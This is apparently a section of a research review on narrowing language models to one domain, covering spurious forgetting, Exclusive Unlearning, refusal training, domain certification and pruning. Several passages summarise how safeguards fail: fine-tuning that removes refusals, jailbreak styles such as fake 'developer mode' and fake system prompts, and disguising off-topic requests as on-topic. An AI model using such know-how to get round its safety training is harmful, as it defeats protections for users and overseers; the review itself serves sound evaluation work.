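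| miniF2F (school competitions) | 14.3 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 85.2 |

After training with one search tool for mathematics, the model regained most of its ability to call functions for weather, databases and file systems. The finished version also recovered, with its score on the expert-written functions rising from 18.1 to 85.8 per cent.

The model kept its ability in the retained domain. On ProofNet, it went from solving 40 of 186 problems to solving 48. Of those 48 proofs, 45 used a theorem that the search had returned, so the gain probably came from looking up theorems. On miniF2F, the model solved five fewer problems, and the finished version lost more, falling from 87.7 to 83.2 per cent.

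The recovery was incomplete. The retrained model called tools when it shouldn't, probably because every trace contained a search and none showed a case where searching was pointless. It also regained little of its ability to use tools over a long exchange or to manage a stored memory. Training on all 18,000 traces left it worse at multi-turn tasks than training on 100.

The recovery also took more resources than "a hundred examples" suggests. The traces were the best of a large and expensive collection, and their tool-use parts came from Qwen3-32B, which had never lost the ability to use tools. These requirements would not stop an attacker, though, since anyone can download Qwen3-32B.

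Chung and colleagues argue that specialisation suppressed tool use rather than destroying it. Part of their evidence is that results level off at about 100 traces, whereas a model learning from scratch should keep improving with more data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they cut the number of passes as the data grew, so the runs differed more in the variety of traces than in the amount of training. They also stress that the traces used a different call format from the benchmark, XML instead of JSON. But their published prompt has the model write a JSON object between XML tags, so the formats were fairly close.

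The transfer to unfamiliar functions is better evidence. One part of the benchmark requires the model to choose among several functions and call more than one in a single answer. The model's score on this part rose from 1.5 to 81.5 per cent, and it is hard to see how 100 mathematics searches could have taught that from nothing. Giving the same traces to a comparable model trained without tool use would settle the question, but nobody has run this control.

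Chung and colleagues also measured only one lost skill, tool use, so their experiment doesn't show how much Goedel-Prover-V2 had lost in conversation, history or Portuguese, or whether the traces brought any of it back. Lin and colleagues were trying to build a good prover, not to remove tool use, so the case shows a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. A company that narrowed a model this way could say that the model rarely calls tools in practice, but not that the skill would be hard to restore.

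### Averaging weights

Before making the traces, Chung and colleagues tried a simpler repair: blending each weight in Goedel-Prover-V2 with the matching weight in Qwen3-32B, which was possible because the models have the same architecture. They tested mixtures in steps of 10 per cent. As the share of Qwen3-32B rose, the ability to call tools returned but proofs got worse, and no mixture was good at both. Lin and colleagues had already averaged the prover with its base model after each training stage to keep its proofs varied, but the finished model still scored only 18.1 per cent on tool calls.

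A finer blend can work, at least in robotics. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, studied PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. Other developers had fine-tuned it to control robot arms, which cut its score on a picture-question test from 53.8 to below 10. Averaging failed here as well. An equal mix of the original and fine-tuned models scored 21.7 on the picture questions and completed no robot tasks.

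Aissi and colleagues then subtracted the original weights from the robot model's weights and split the difference in each layer into separate components. They trained only one number for each component, between 0 and 1, which set how much of that component to keep. The best merged model scored 48.7 on the picture test and completed 88 to 93 per cent of the robot tasks, about as many as the robot model.

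The damage can be concentrated in a few layers. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 further on text in 32 languages, which made it worse at reading comprehension. Resetting six middle layers to their original weights recovered 5.9 percentage points but made translation worse.

These repairs show that one network can hold both the old skill and the new one, but not that the narrowed model still contained the old skill. The repairs put original weights back, and anyone who has those weights already has the skill.

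### Spurious forgetting

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control exactly what a model has learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 100,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, and trained a small model on their biographies. They then taught the model to answer questions about these people, and finally fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

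Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. To find out whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the tested facts, so the model could answer correctly only if it still stored them. It scored nearly 100 per cent when retrained from step 150, and 96 per cent when retrained from the end of fine-tuning.

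Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance on a task as "Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to that kind of request. The first 150 steps mostly undid the changes that had taught the model to answer questions about the original people. Later steps changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, which left most of the stored facts intact. When the researchers froze the lowest layers during fine-tuning, accuracy on the old task ended at 44 per cent instead of 11 per cent.

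A model can lose and regain its refusals in the same way. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100 per cent to 0, and training it on ten refusals raised the score to about 99 per cent. Fine-tuning only on medical data can also weaken refusals.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out a mechanism. When a network processes a question about an old fact, it produces an internal state, *h*, from which its last layer reads off the answer. Questions such as "Where does Ana work?" and "Where does Ben work?" have a lot in common, so part of each state is shared. In their simplified model, training on new facts first moves the state for every old fact by roughly

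change in *h* ≈ −α × (average error gradient on the new facts)

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the questions share. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old states move together. If the new answers come from one part of the vocabulary, the move pushes every prediction towards that part and the old answers stop appearing. But the states keep their positions relative to one another, and those positions are what distinguish Ana's employer from Ben's.

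If this is right, undoing the common movement should bring the old facts back. Palit and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B, a real language model with a billion parameters, on new facts, then removing the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

They also found a slower process that shifts each old fact separately and builds up as training continues. It causes real loss, which removing the common movement does not reverse. Long fine-tuning on one domain may therefore destroy some facts and only hide others.

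Something similar probably happened to Goedel-Prover-V2, although these experiments tested facts, not skills such as calling tools. In its training data, the right response to a problem was always reasoning followed by a proof. Training could make that response overwhelmingly likely without destroying the parts of the network that choose a function and fill in its arguments. A fairly small change near the start of an answer can alter everything the model writes after it.

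Small corrections can also restore general ability more broadly. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attached a side network with about 0.13 per cent as many parameters as the main model to specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. This raised their average on 15 general tests to 93.4 per cent of the original models' level, and they kept 99.5 per cent of their specialist performance. Recovery was easier here than it might be elsewhere, because the specialisation had trained only small add-ons and left the original weights unchanged. The system that generated the side networks had also been trained on general questions with answers, so some of the regained ability may have come from that system rather than from the original models.

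### Scores below guessing

Some narrowed models score so badly that the score itself is suspect. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (RecGPT Team, 2026) describes a recommendation system for the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The team started from the general model Qwen3-14B, added 65,536 tokens that serve as product codes, and trained the model to link the codes with product descriptions and to predict what shoppers would click next. They trained one version with general text and instructions mixed in, at about 10 per cent of the data in the first stage and 20 per cent in the second, and another version without any.

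The version trained with general data kept most of its abilities. The version trained without it scored 0.12 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, and 0.01 per cent on a Chinese equivalent.

Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on MMLU. To score 0.12 per cent, a model has to give almost no valid answers, perhaps because it writes product codes where the test expects a letter. The score doesn't show that the model lost nearly all its knowledge in a "catastrophic collapse", as the team claims, because a model that had lost every fact but still picked a letter would have scored about 200 times higher. The report doesn't describe comparing the probabilities the model gives to the four letters, which would be an easy first check, or running a relearning test, which would be more informative.

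Its other scores are harder to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the version without general data scored 4.7 per cent, down from 94.3 for Qwen3-14B. Guessing would score close to zero because the answers are numbers. The model may have lost the ability to do arithmetic, the ability to present an answer, or both.

Robot models show the same pattern. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, was trained on robot data alone. Its score on a yes-or-no test fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent, though guessing would score about 50 per cent. The paper concludes that the training overwrote the features needed for such questions, but again the score is not enough to establish this.

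Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatVLA*, interpret a similar result differently. Their robot-trained model scored zero on every picture-question test and gave no coherent answers. Adding short, formulaic sentences of reasoning to the robot data alone raised the scores well above zero, which suggests that the model had kept much of its ability. After the robot stage, they trained their final model on ordinary images and text, and it scored 37.4 on a test of university-level questions, close to the original model's 41.1. This score doesn't isolate the effect of relearning, because they also gave the model separate sub-networks for robot control and for language.

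Leaving out general data did not make the Taobao model a better specialist. It translated between product codes and descriptions as well as the version trained with general data. But when the team compared its predicted product categories with what shoppers clicked over two weeks, its hit rate was 0.225, against 0.305 for the other version. Qwen3-14B, which had no training on Taobao's products, scored 0.228.

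## Forgetting everything except medicine or mathematics

The Taobao and robot models lost general skills as a side effect of fine-tuning. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) caused this kind of loss on purpose. They chose a domain to keep, such as medicine, and trained the model to forget everything else.

### Naming what to keep

Ordinary unlearning needs a forget set, a collection of text that represents the unwanted domain. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) explains that the results depend heavily on this set, which takes a lot of work to assemble for each new domain. The paper proposes having a language model write the set in the style of a textbook.

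Choosing the forget set is difficult even for a small target. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) gives the example of a model that should stop reproducing a song's lyrics but still answer factual questions about the song. For a medical assistant, the forget set would have to cover programming, contracts, Portuguese and everything else a general model can do outside medicine.

Sasaki and colleagues were mainly worried about harmful answers, which present the same difficulty because nobody can list every harmful request or every jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training). A developer who names only medicine as the subject to keep doesn't need such a list. The model also loses harmless skills outside medicine. That would ruin a general assistant, but it is the goal when narrowing a model.

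### The training objective

Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

L = λ × L_forget + (1 − λ) × L_retain

The retention term, L_retain, is the ordinary loss on examples from the domain to keep. Sasaki and colleagues used medical instructions with answers in one set of experiments and mathematics problems with worked solutions in another. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much forgetting counts.

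The forgetting term is the average log-probability of text that the model itself writes, which can be rewritten as

L_forget = KL(model's predictions ‖ uniform) − T log V

T is the length of the text in tokens and V is the vocabulary size. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. Since T log V is fixed, training can lower this term only by making the predictions more uniform. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a version that had forgotten everything would have a loss of about 11.8 per token on any text and would write random tokens.

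Sasaki and colleagues replaced the forget set with text generated by the model itself, on the theory that this text reflects the model's knowledge. They had each model generate 40,000 exchanges, each with a 64-token user message and a 128-token reply, using settings that made its word choices unusually varied. This worked better than using text from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large mixed collection.

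The results still depend on how much the invented text covers. When the invented messages were only 16 tokens long, the smallest Llama model gave harmful answers to 33 to 40 per cent of jailbreak prompts, compared with almost none in the standard set-up. Less varied text also left it answering 17 to 31 per cent of harmful questions asked directly. A skill that rarely appears in the model's own writing might therefore remain.

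An earlier paper by the same group, *排他的逆学習* (佐々木, 中山 and colleagues, 2026), explains two of the design choices. In that version, the text came from the model as it was before training, because a model that is forgetting soon stops writing normal text. The group chose a uniform target because the loss then settles at a finite value. The common alternative, pushing the probability of the forget text lower and lower, has no natural stopping point, and scores in the retained domain fell sharply when the group tried it.

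### Turning gibberish into a refusal

A model trained this way responds with gibberish when asked about a subject it was trained to forget. The paper's examples are strings of unrelated words, including "hypertension", "cholesterol" and "appendix", so some medical vocabulary from the retention data still appears in these responses.

Sasaki and colleagues added a rule for replacing the gibberish with a refusal. The model generates 256 tokens, and a program checks the model's predictions at 32 random positions. If they are close enough to uniform, the user sees "I can't answer the instruction."

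"Close enough" is fairly loose. The program's measure is equivalent to the average entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. The threshold of 5.0 corresponds to an even choice among about 150 tokens, far fewer than 128,000. Lower thresholds of 1 and 3 gave nearly the same results on harmful requests.

The rule is software outside the model, but someone who removes it gets the gibberish, rather than the working code they would get by removing a filter that deletes a capable programmer's code.

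### Results for a three-billion-parameter model

Sasaki and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They used two sets of harmful questions, 317 in all, and combined each question with 20 jailbreak prompts. Some prompts asked the model to play a villain or enter a fake "developer mode", and others split the question into pieces. A separate model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

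The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama with medicine as the retained domain. All figures are percentages, and the ranges cover the two question sets. "Preference training" teaches the model to favour safe answers over unsafe ones, and Eraser is an unlearning method that adds random text to the listed harmful questions. Preference training, Eraser and ordinary unlearning all included training on the medical data.

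| Version | Medical multiple choice | Harmful answers, asked directly | Harmful answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9 or 47.7 | 2.0–4.6 | 10.2–18.1 |
| Fine-tuned on medicine only | 45.0 | 9.0–18.9 | 58.9–60.3 |
| Preference training | 50.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 2.5–3.5 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 47.0 | 0.0 | 23.3–25.5 |
| Eraser | 45.0 | 0.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Exclusive Unlearning | 44.7 | 0.0 | 0.1–0.2 |

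Fine-tuning on medicine alone made the model much less safe. Although the medical examples were harmless, the share of jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful answer rose to about 60 per cent. Harmful answers to direct questions also became more common in all four models. Fine-tuning on mathematics had mixed effects. Harmful answers did not increase in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but they rose from 7 to 61 per cent on one question set in the smaller Llama. A company that narrows a model only by fine-tuning may therefore end up with a product that is more dangerous outside its domain than the original model.

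Exclusive Unlearning brought harmful answers close to zero, as one would expect from a model that writes gibberish about everything except medicine. Eraser did nearly as well on this model, and preference training did better on the medical tests, but Exclusive Unlearning was more consistent across models. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo still gave harmful answers to 40 to 45 per cent of jailbreak prompts after Eraser and 26 to 29 per cent after preference training, compared with at most 0.3 per cent after Exclusive Unlearning.

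It is harder to tell whether the model kept all of its medical skill. The paper gives the original model's score as 42.9 in one place and 47.7 in another, so narrowing either raised the score by about two points or lowered it by three. OLMo-7B's score fell from 50.6 to 47.5, though fine-tuning alone lowered it by nearly as much.

Results were better for written answers, which GPT-5 graded from 1 to 5. The Llama model's average grade on a set of medical instructions rose from 3.69 to 3.99, about the same as with fine-tuning alone. Its answers became more accurate and concise but slightly less useful and harder to understand.

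All four models were weak at medicine to begin with. Guessing would score a little under 30 on the multiple-choice tests, so the Llama model had only 15 to 20 points of medical skill to lose. Nobody has shown that a model nearly as good as the best medical systems would keep its medical skill after the same treatment.

The mathematics version had similar results. The model's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 18.5 to 60.4 per cent, compared with 66.3 per cent for fine-tuning alone. Harmful answers again fell almost to zero.

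### What the medical model could still do

Sasaki and colleagues also gave the medical version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama tests that had nothing to do with medicine.

| Test | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 70.5 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 39.4 | 34.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 50 | 75.8 | 60.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 50.7 | 29.5 |
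| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 25 | 39.3 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, written answers) | about 0 | 18.5 | 0.0 |

Every score fell, but those on the two science tests and PIQA stayed well above chance. The multiple-choice scores come from comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, which is the check missing from the Taobao report. A model can score well this way even if it would write gibberish when asked the same question in conversation. Anyone with the weights can also read those probabilities and recover some answers without any training.

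The score of zero on GSM8K is as ambiguous as the Taobao model's low score, because this model had to write out its answers. A medical assistant needs some arithmetic to calculate doses, but Sasaki and colleagues don't report a separate test of that.

Medicine's lack of a clear boundary partly explains the surviving scores. Among the general requests that the model had not forgotten, Sasaki and colleagues found many with some connection to health, such as what to cook for a sick girlfriend, how to fall asleep, and what genes are made of. They also mapped the model's internal states and found that some general requests were close to the medical ones, while harmful requests were far away. But the surviving requests also included an apology to a customer for a late order and a question about nuclear fusion, which are hard to explain by closeness to medicine.

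Ordinary unlearning, in which a developer specifies what to forget rather than what to keep, also has trouble drawing the boundary. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) points out that the knowledge to keep is "everything else", which nobody can list, and that forgetting tends to spread into related concepts. A developer who tries to remove programming may also damage the model's logic, just as one who tries to keep only medicine will probably keep some biology too.

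The dangerous questions closest to medicine matter most for safety. A medical model needs information about which drugs are lethal together and how infections spread. Exclusive Unlearning cannot remove the harmful uses of knowledge in the domain it retains, and Sasaki and colleagues don't report separate results for harmful questions about drugs or pathogens.

### Four hundred ordinary instructions

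The forgetting did not last through further training. Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a narrowed model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, such as writing a recipe, and the rate of harmful answers rose to about 40 per cent. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without erasing them, and recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

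The paper doesn't specify which model or question set this figure refers to, so there is no exact baseline. The figure is well above the original 3-billion-parameter Llama's rate on jailbreak prompts, but below the smaller Llama's, which was over 50 per cent. The judge measured only whether answers were unsafe, not whether they were correct, so the test doesn't show how much technical knowledge returned.

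Even so, the result is strong evidence that the ability to answer harmful questions was suppressed rather than lost, because four hundred everyday instructions are far too few to reteach a model to answer them fluently. A little training on one kind of request brought back answers to another, much as a hundred theorem-proving traces restored Goedel-Prover-V2's general tool use. The general instructions probably taught the model to write coherently outside medicine again, and coherent text would no longer trigger the refusal rule.

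A hospital that keeps the weights private could use these results to support a use claim. It could also make an as-shipped claim about harmful answers, limited to the kinds of jailbreak that Sasaki and colleagues tried. It could not claim that the model can do nothing outside medicine, given the science scores, or make a cost claim of any useful size.

Sasaki and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by never teaching the model anything else. They gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama random weights and trained it only on the 40,000 medical examples. It produced strings such as "the the the the" and scored close to zero. A version trained on mathematics mostly repeated digits.

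This shows that 40,000 examples can't teach a model to write, which is unsurprising because ordinary pretraining uses trillions of tokens. It also shows that the narrowed models got their fluency, and probably most of their medical knowledge, from their earlier general pretraining. It leaves open whether a model could learn medicine from a much larger collection of purely medical text.

### Teaching a model to refuse off-topic requests

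Another approach, which takes less compute, leaves the model's skills in place and teaches it to decline requests outside its job. Working at IBM, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of doing this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. In one experiment, they allowed Mistral-7B, a general model, to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and continuing stories. They then trained it to refuse mathematics and program-execution tasks, and tested it on those and on other off-topic requests not included in the training.

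Fine-tuning the model to reply "I cannot answer that." worked well only on familiar kinds of request. The model refused 95 per cent of the mathematics and program tasks but 28 per cent of the unfamiliar requests. With a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, it refused 70 and 42 per cent respectively. In other experiments, fine-tuning did much better when the training included many kinds of off-topic request, but the developer then still has to list what to exclude.

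Two other methods generalised better. The first, called circuit breakers, trains the model so that its internal states on off-topic requests point in a direction unrelated to the original one. This usually reduces the answer to repeated tokens, a little like the gibberish from Exclusive Unlearning. It stopped all the familiar off-topic requests and 79 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The second is a small classifier that uses the model's internal states to allow or block each request. It stopped 91 per cent of the unfamiliar off-topic requests, but also 19 per cent of the requests it should have allowed.

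Yunis and colleagues then compared the model's internal states before and after training. Refusal fine-tuning left the states for off-topic requests almost unchanged until near the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, as one would expect if it merely suppressed the skill. Circuit breakers changed the states throughout the prompt, although less for unfamiliar requests. The researchers did not retrain the models to see how fast the skills came back.

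The methods also had trouble with adversarial prompts, such as a second, fake system prompt or an allowed task followed by a forbidden one. Circuit breakers and the classifier generally held up best, but Yunis and colleagues judged no method close to perfect. Trained refusal can therefore support a use claim if the company checks it against real conversations, but it can hardly support an as-shipped claim.

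System prompts are particularly weak against disguised requests. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn 20 general models into assistants with specific jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments. They asked each assistant plain exam questions on unrelated subjects, then had another model rewrite the questions to look like part of the assistant's job. Qwen-3, with 235 billion parameters, refused 99 per cent of the plain questions and 29 per cent of the disguised ones. Llama-3.3, with 70 billion parameters, refused 70 per cent and 4 per cent.

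The share of questions that got through rose from 12 to 83 per cent on average across those two models and Gemma-3. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the size of the increase, 71, as the second figure.) Reminding the model of its job in the prompt raised Llama-3.3's combined score for accepting and refusing correctly by 41 per cent.

Exclusive Unlearning has not been tested this way. Its jailbreak prompts used role-play and odd formats to disguise harmful questions, and the model represented these prompts very differently from medical requests. A question rewritten as a patient's query would presumably be represented much more like the medical requests, which the model still answers coherently. Someone who describes a spreadsheet macro as a question about hypertension might therefore get further than someone who uses role-play.

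Activation steering adjusts a model's internal states while it runs, and researchers disagree about how well it can induce refusals. Lei and colleagues found that it gave little benefit. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports better results in models that answer questions about images, where steering beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 comparisons. However, each fine-tuned model had only 200 training examples, and fine-tuning works poorly with few examples. Steering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can turn it off.

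### A mathematical bound on off-topic answers

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a guarantee that covers every possible prompt. Their system pairs a general model with a small "guide" model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The general model proposes an answer *y*, and the system releases it only if

log₂ [ L(*y* given the prompt) / G(*y*) ] ≤ k × N

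where L and G are the probabilities that the general model and the guide give to the answer, N is its length in tokens, and k sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the system tries again, up to T times, and then declines.

The guarantee follows in two steps. The system can release an answer only if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) × G(*y*), so a single try produces that answer with at most this probability. With T tries, the probability is at most T times as large:

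P(system gives *y*, for any prompt) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(*y*)

The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so no wording of the prompt can raise the bound. A guide trained only on medical text gives a tiny probability to a tax-fraud plan, which makes the bound tiny too.

Emde and colleagues built a medical version from Llama-3-8B and a guide with 184 million parameters. When they set the bound at one in 100,000 for each off-topic answer in their test set, the system wrongly rejected 15 per cent of medical answers. Its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent. A bound of one in ten billion cut the score to 47.7 per cent. The guide performs poorly as a medical model, but it only has to distinguish medical text from other text.

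This method comes closer than the others to the numerical guarantee Aguirre wants, and it supports an as-shipped claim about particular answers. But the bound applies to each answer separately. A program that sorts a list can be written in an enormous number of ways, so keeping the probability of each version below one in 100,000 doesn't usefully limit the chance of getting one of them. Emde and colleagues couldn't add up the bounds over all off-topic answers, so they checked a sample.

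Because the guide does not use the prompt, the system can also release an answer that fits the domain but not the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that replies "Once a year" when asked how often to shower.

The bound holds only when the guide is used. Llama-3-8B keeps all its skills, and a customer who has its weights can run it without the guide, so the method doesn't support any claim about how hard it is to recover skills outside the domain.

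## Pruning a general network down to one skill

Refusal training and guide models leave the unwanted skill in the weights. Pruning deletes weights, so nobody can switch the deleted parts back on. But it can narrow a model cleanly only if the unwanted skills sit in different parts of the network from the wanted one. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested whether skills are separated this way. They also examined why a developer might have to start from a general network instead of training a narrow one from scratch.

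### A skill that networks could not learn alone

Michaud and colleagues used puzzles made of strings of zeros and ones. The first few digits of each string are control bits, which select a puzzle, and the rest are task bits. Each control bit corresponds to a fixed set of task bits. When a control bit is on, the network must output the parity of its set, meaning whether the set contains an odd or even number of ones.

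Suppose there are two control bits and six task bits. The first control bit stands for task bits 1, 4 and 6, and the second for task bits 2, 3 and 5. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0, the first set contains two ones, so the answer to the first puzzle is "even". The second set contains one, so the answer to the second puzzle is "odd". When both control bits are on, the network has to combine the sets, which contain three ones in total, and answer "odd". It has to learn from examples which task bits belong to each control bit.

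The real experiment had four control bits, each standing for four of 64 task bits, so the combined puzzle depended on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple puzzles and the combined one, and 27 learned the combined puzzle within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on the combined puzzle alone, and none learned it within that limit.

Parity is hard to learn because tracking only some of the relevant bits doesn't help. A network that tracks 15 of the 16 still does no better than guessing, since the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no useful signal until the network has found nearly the whole set. A set of four bits is much easier to find, and a network that has learned the four simple puzzles only needs to combine their results.

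Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer of the network computes the simple parities and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined puzzle faster than networks with one, and more of them learned it (27 of 40, compared with 19). But the simple puzzles also helped networks with one hidden layer, so this can't be the full explanation.

They describe the task as "fairly contrived" and note that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text. The training mix was also much narrower than a language model's, containing only the four components of the combined skill. A developer who knew all the components of medical reasoning might be able to train a model on them alone, without Portuguese or contract law. But nobody knows all of them, and general pretraining may work partly because it happens to cover most of them.

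### Scoring neurons and deleting them

If a developer does have to start with a general network, the next problem is deciding what to delete. Michaud and colleagues give each part of the network an ablation score, which measures how much the wanted task depends on it. A part *g* might be one neuron with all its incoming and outgoing weights. Its score is

s(*g*) = | average loss without *g* − average loss with *g* |

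where both averages are over examples of the wanted task. Greedy pruning ranks the parts by score and deletes them from the lowest upwards until the network is small enough.

This method doesn't account for how parts work together. If two neurons do the same job, each may score close to zero because the other can do the job without it, and greedy pruning may then delete both. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might separate skills better.

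Testing every neuron in a language model this way would take too long, so for larger models they estimate the score from the gradient:

ŝ(*g*) = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) × θᵢ |, summed over the weights θᵢ in *g*

The gradient ∂L/∂θᵢ measures how fast the loss L changes as the weight θᵢ changes. Multiplying it by the weight's distance from zero gives an attribution score, a rough estimate of how much deleting the weight would change the loss. One gradient calculation is enough to score every weight in the network.

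### Entangled skills and the group-lasso penalty

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of parity puzzles to test whether pruning could separate two skills. Each family had three simple puzzles and a combined one, and the families used different task bits. They then tried to prune the networks so that they could still solve family A's combined puzzle but not family B's.

Although the puzzles had nothing in common, some neurons had high ablation scores for both. Accuracy on A dropped quickly as pruning began, but 1,000 more training steps on A restored it, even in heavily pruned networks. That is too little training to learn a combined puzzle from scratch, so part of the skill must have survived. Even when the researchers pruned as far as they could while keeping A recoverable to 98 per cent accuracy, a little retraining often brought back part of B, the unwanted skill.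 In other networks B was permanently lost. The outcome depended on the random weights that training had started from.

Skills become entangled because training rewards correct outputs regardless of whether each skill has its own neurons. Many researchers also think networks represent more features than they have neurons, which would force features to share neurons. This is called the superposition hypothesis.

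Michaud and colleagues then gave the networks extra training on A alone, with a group-lasso penalty added to the loss:

total = loss on A + λ × Σ over parts *g* of √(Σ θᵢ² over the weights in *g*)

For each neuron, the square root gives the overall size of its weights. The penalty adds up these sizes, and λ sets how much they count. A more common penalty, the sum of squared weights, has a weaker effect as the weights shrink, so it tends to leave many small ones. The group-lasso penalty pushes a neuron's weights towards zero with the same force however small they get. The loss on A counteracts this push if A needs the neuron, but not if the neuron serves only B.

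After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could delete more of the network without losing A. Short retraining could not recover B at any level of pruning, which suggests that the penalty had removed B and not just suppressed it. Like Exclusive Unlearning, this training needed examples only of A.

### Even digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with other ways of making a small specialist. They started with a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each. The specialist had to recognise only even digits, with 97 per cent accuracy. For a given size, pruning needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. It could also produce a specialist with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods couldn't do consistently. The best approach was often to prune heavily straight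 away and then retrain.

In the other comparison, Michaud and colleagues pruned the general model Llama-3.2-1B for predicting Python code. They deleted 50 to 95 per cent of its neurons and 50 to 90 per cent of its residual stream, the channels that carry information from layer to layer. Deleting neurons raised the loss sharply, but further training on Python soon lowered it. For a given model size and amount of Python text, the pruned models had a lower loss than models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

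This budget excludes the pretraining of Llama-3.2-1B, so the advantage applies only to someone who already has a general model. Michaud and colleagues also used the same training settings for models of different sizes, which probably made all of them somewhat worse than they could have been.

The Python comparison omitted the group-lasso penalty because pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient. But the penalty had removed the unwanted skill from the toy networks. A developer who only wants a small, cheap Python model has good reason to leave the penalty out, and the resulting model may keep more of the other skills.

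Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit and Python models outside their domains, so we don't know whether the small digit networks could still tell a seven from a three after a little retraining, or whether the Python models could still answer medical questions.

### Where a skill sits in the network

In the Llama experiment, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest attribution scores. In one comparison, the researchers removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream. The model pruned by attribution score did better at first, but by the time it had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, after 5,365 training steps, the randomly pruned model had reached 1.301.

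If Llama's Python skill had been stored in a small, separate set of neurons, random pruning would have destroyed about half of that set, and the model should have taken longer to recover. The result suggests that the skill is spread widely, with enough duplication for retraining to repair the damage. Other skills are probably spread the same way. If so, deleting half of the neurons would weaken the model's skills in medicine, Portuguese and Python together instead of removing any one of them.

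Another possible explanation is that thousands of training steps covered up a real difference between the two cuts. The attribution scores were also unreliable for residual channels, where their correlation with the true effect of deletion (on a logarithmic scale) was only 0.05, compared with 0.80 for neurons. The "selective" choice of channels was therefore close to random. A better method might find parts that matter mainly for Python.

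Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, found much clearer signs of specialised neurons. They worked with versions of Qwen2.5 that its developers had already specialised in mathematics or programming, and scored each neuron by

selectivity = (average activation on the wanted task − average activation on other text) / standard deviation

The other text consisted of everyday dialogue and questions about short passages. Deleting the most selective 10 per cent of neurons eliminated the target skill but changed the models' answers to the other questions relatively little.

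Deleting the neurons with the lowest selectivity did much less harm. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 94.5 per cent of GSM8K's school problems before pruning, 92.2 per cent after losing a tenth of its neurons and 57.9 per cent after losing 35 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the last figure to 73.8 per cent. Before fine-tuning, selective pruning beat random pruning at every level of pruning. This is consistent with the Llama result, in which selective pruning also led at first but lost its lead after retraining.

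Selective pruning also changed the off-task answers more than random pruning did, which is what a developer narrowing a model would want. But Siam and colleagues measured how similar the answers were to the original model's, not whether they were correct, and they did not retrain the models on the off-task material. Retraining can restore a skill even after its neurons are deleted. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes models fine-tuned to recognise names in text, which regained their performance through retraining after researchers deleted important neurons. During retraining, neurons took on a blend of old and new concepts.

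### Expert models with their general skills intact

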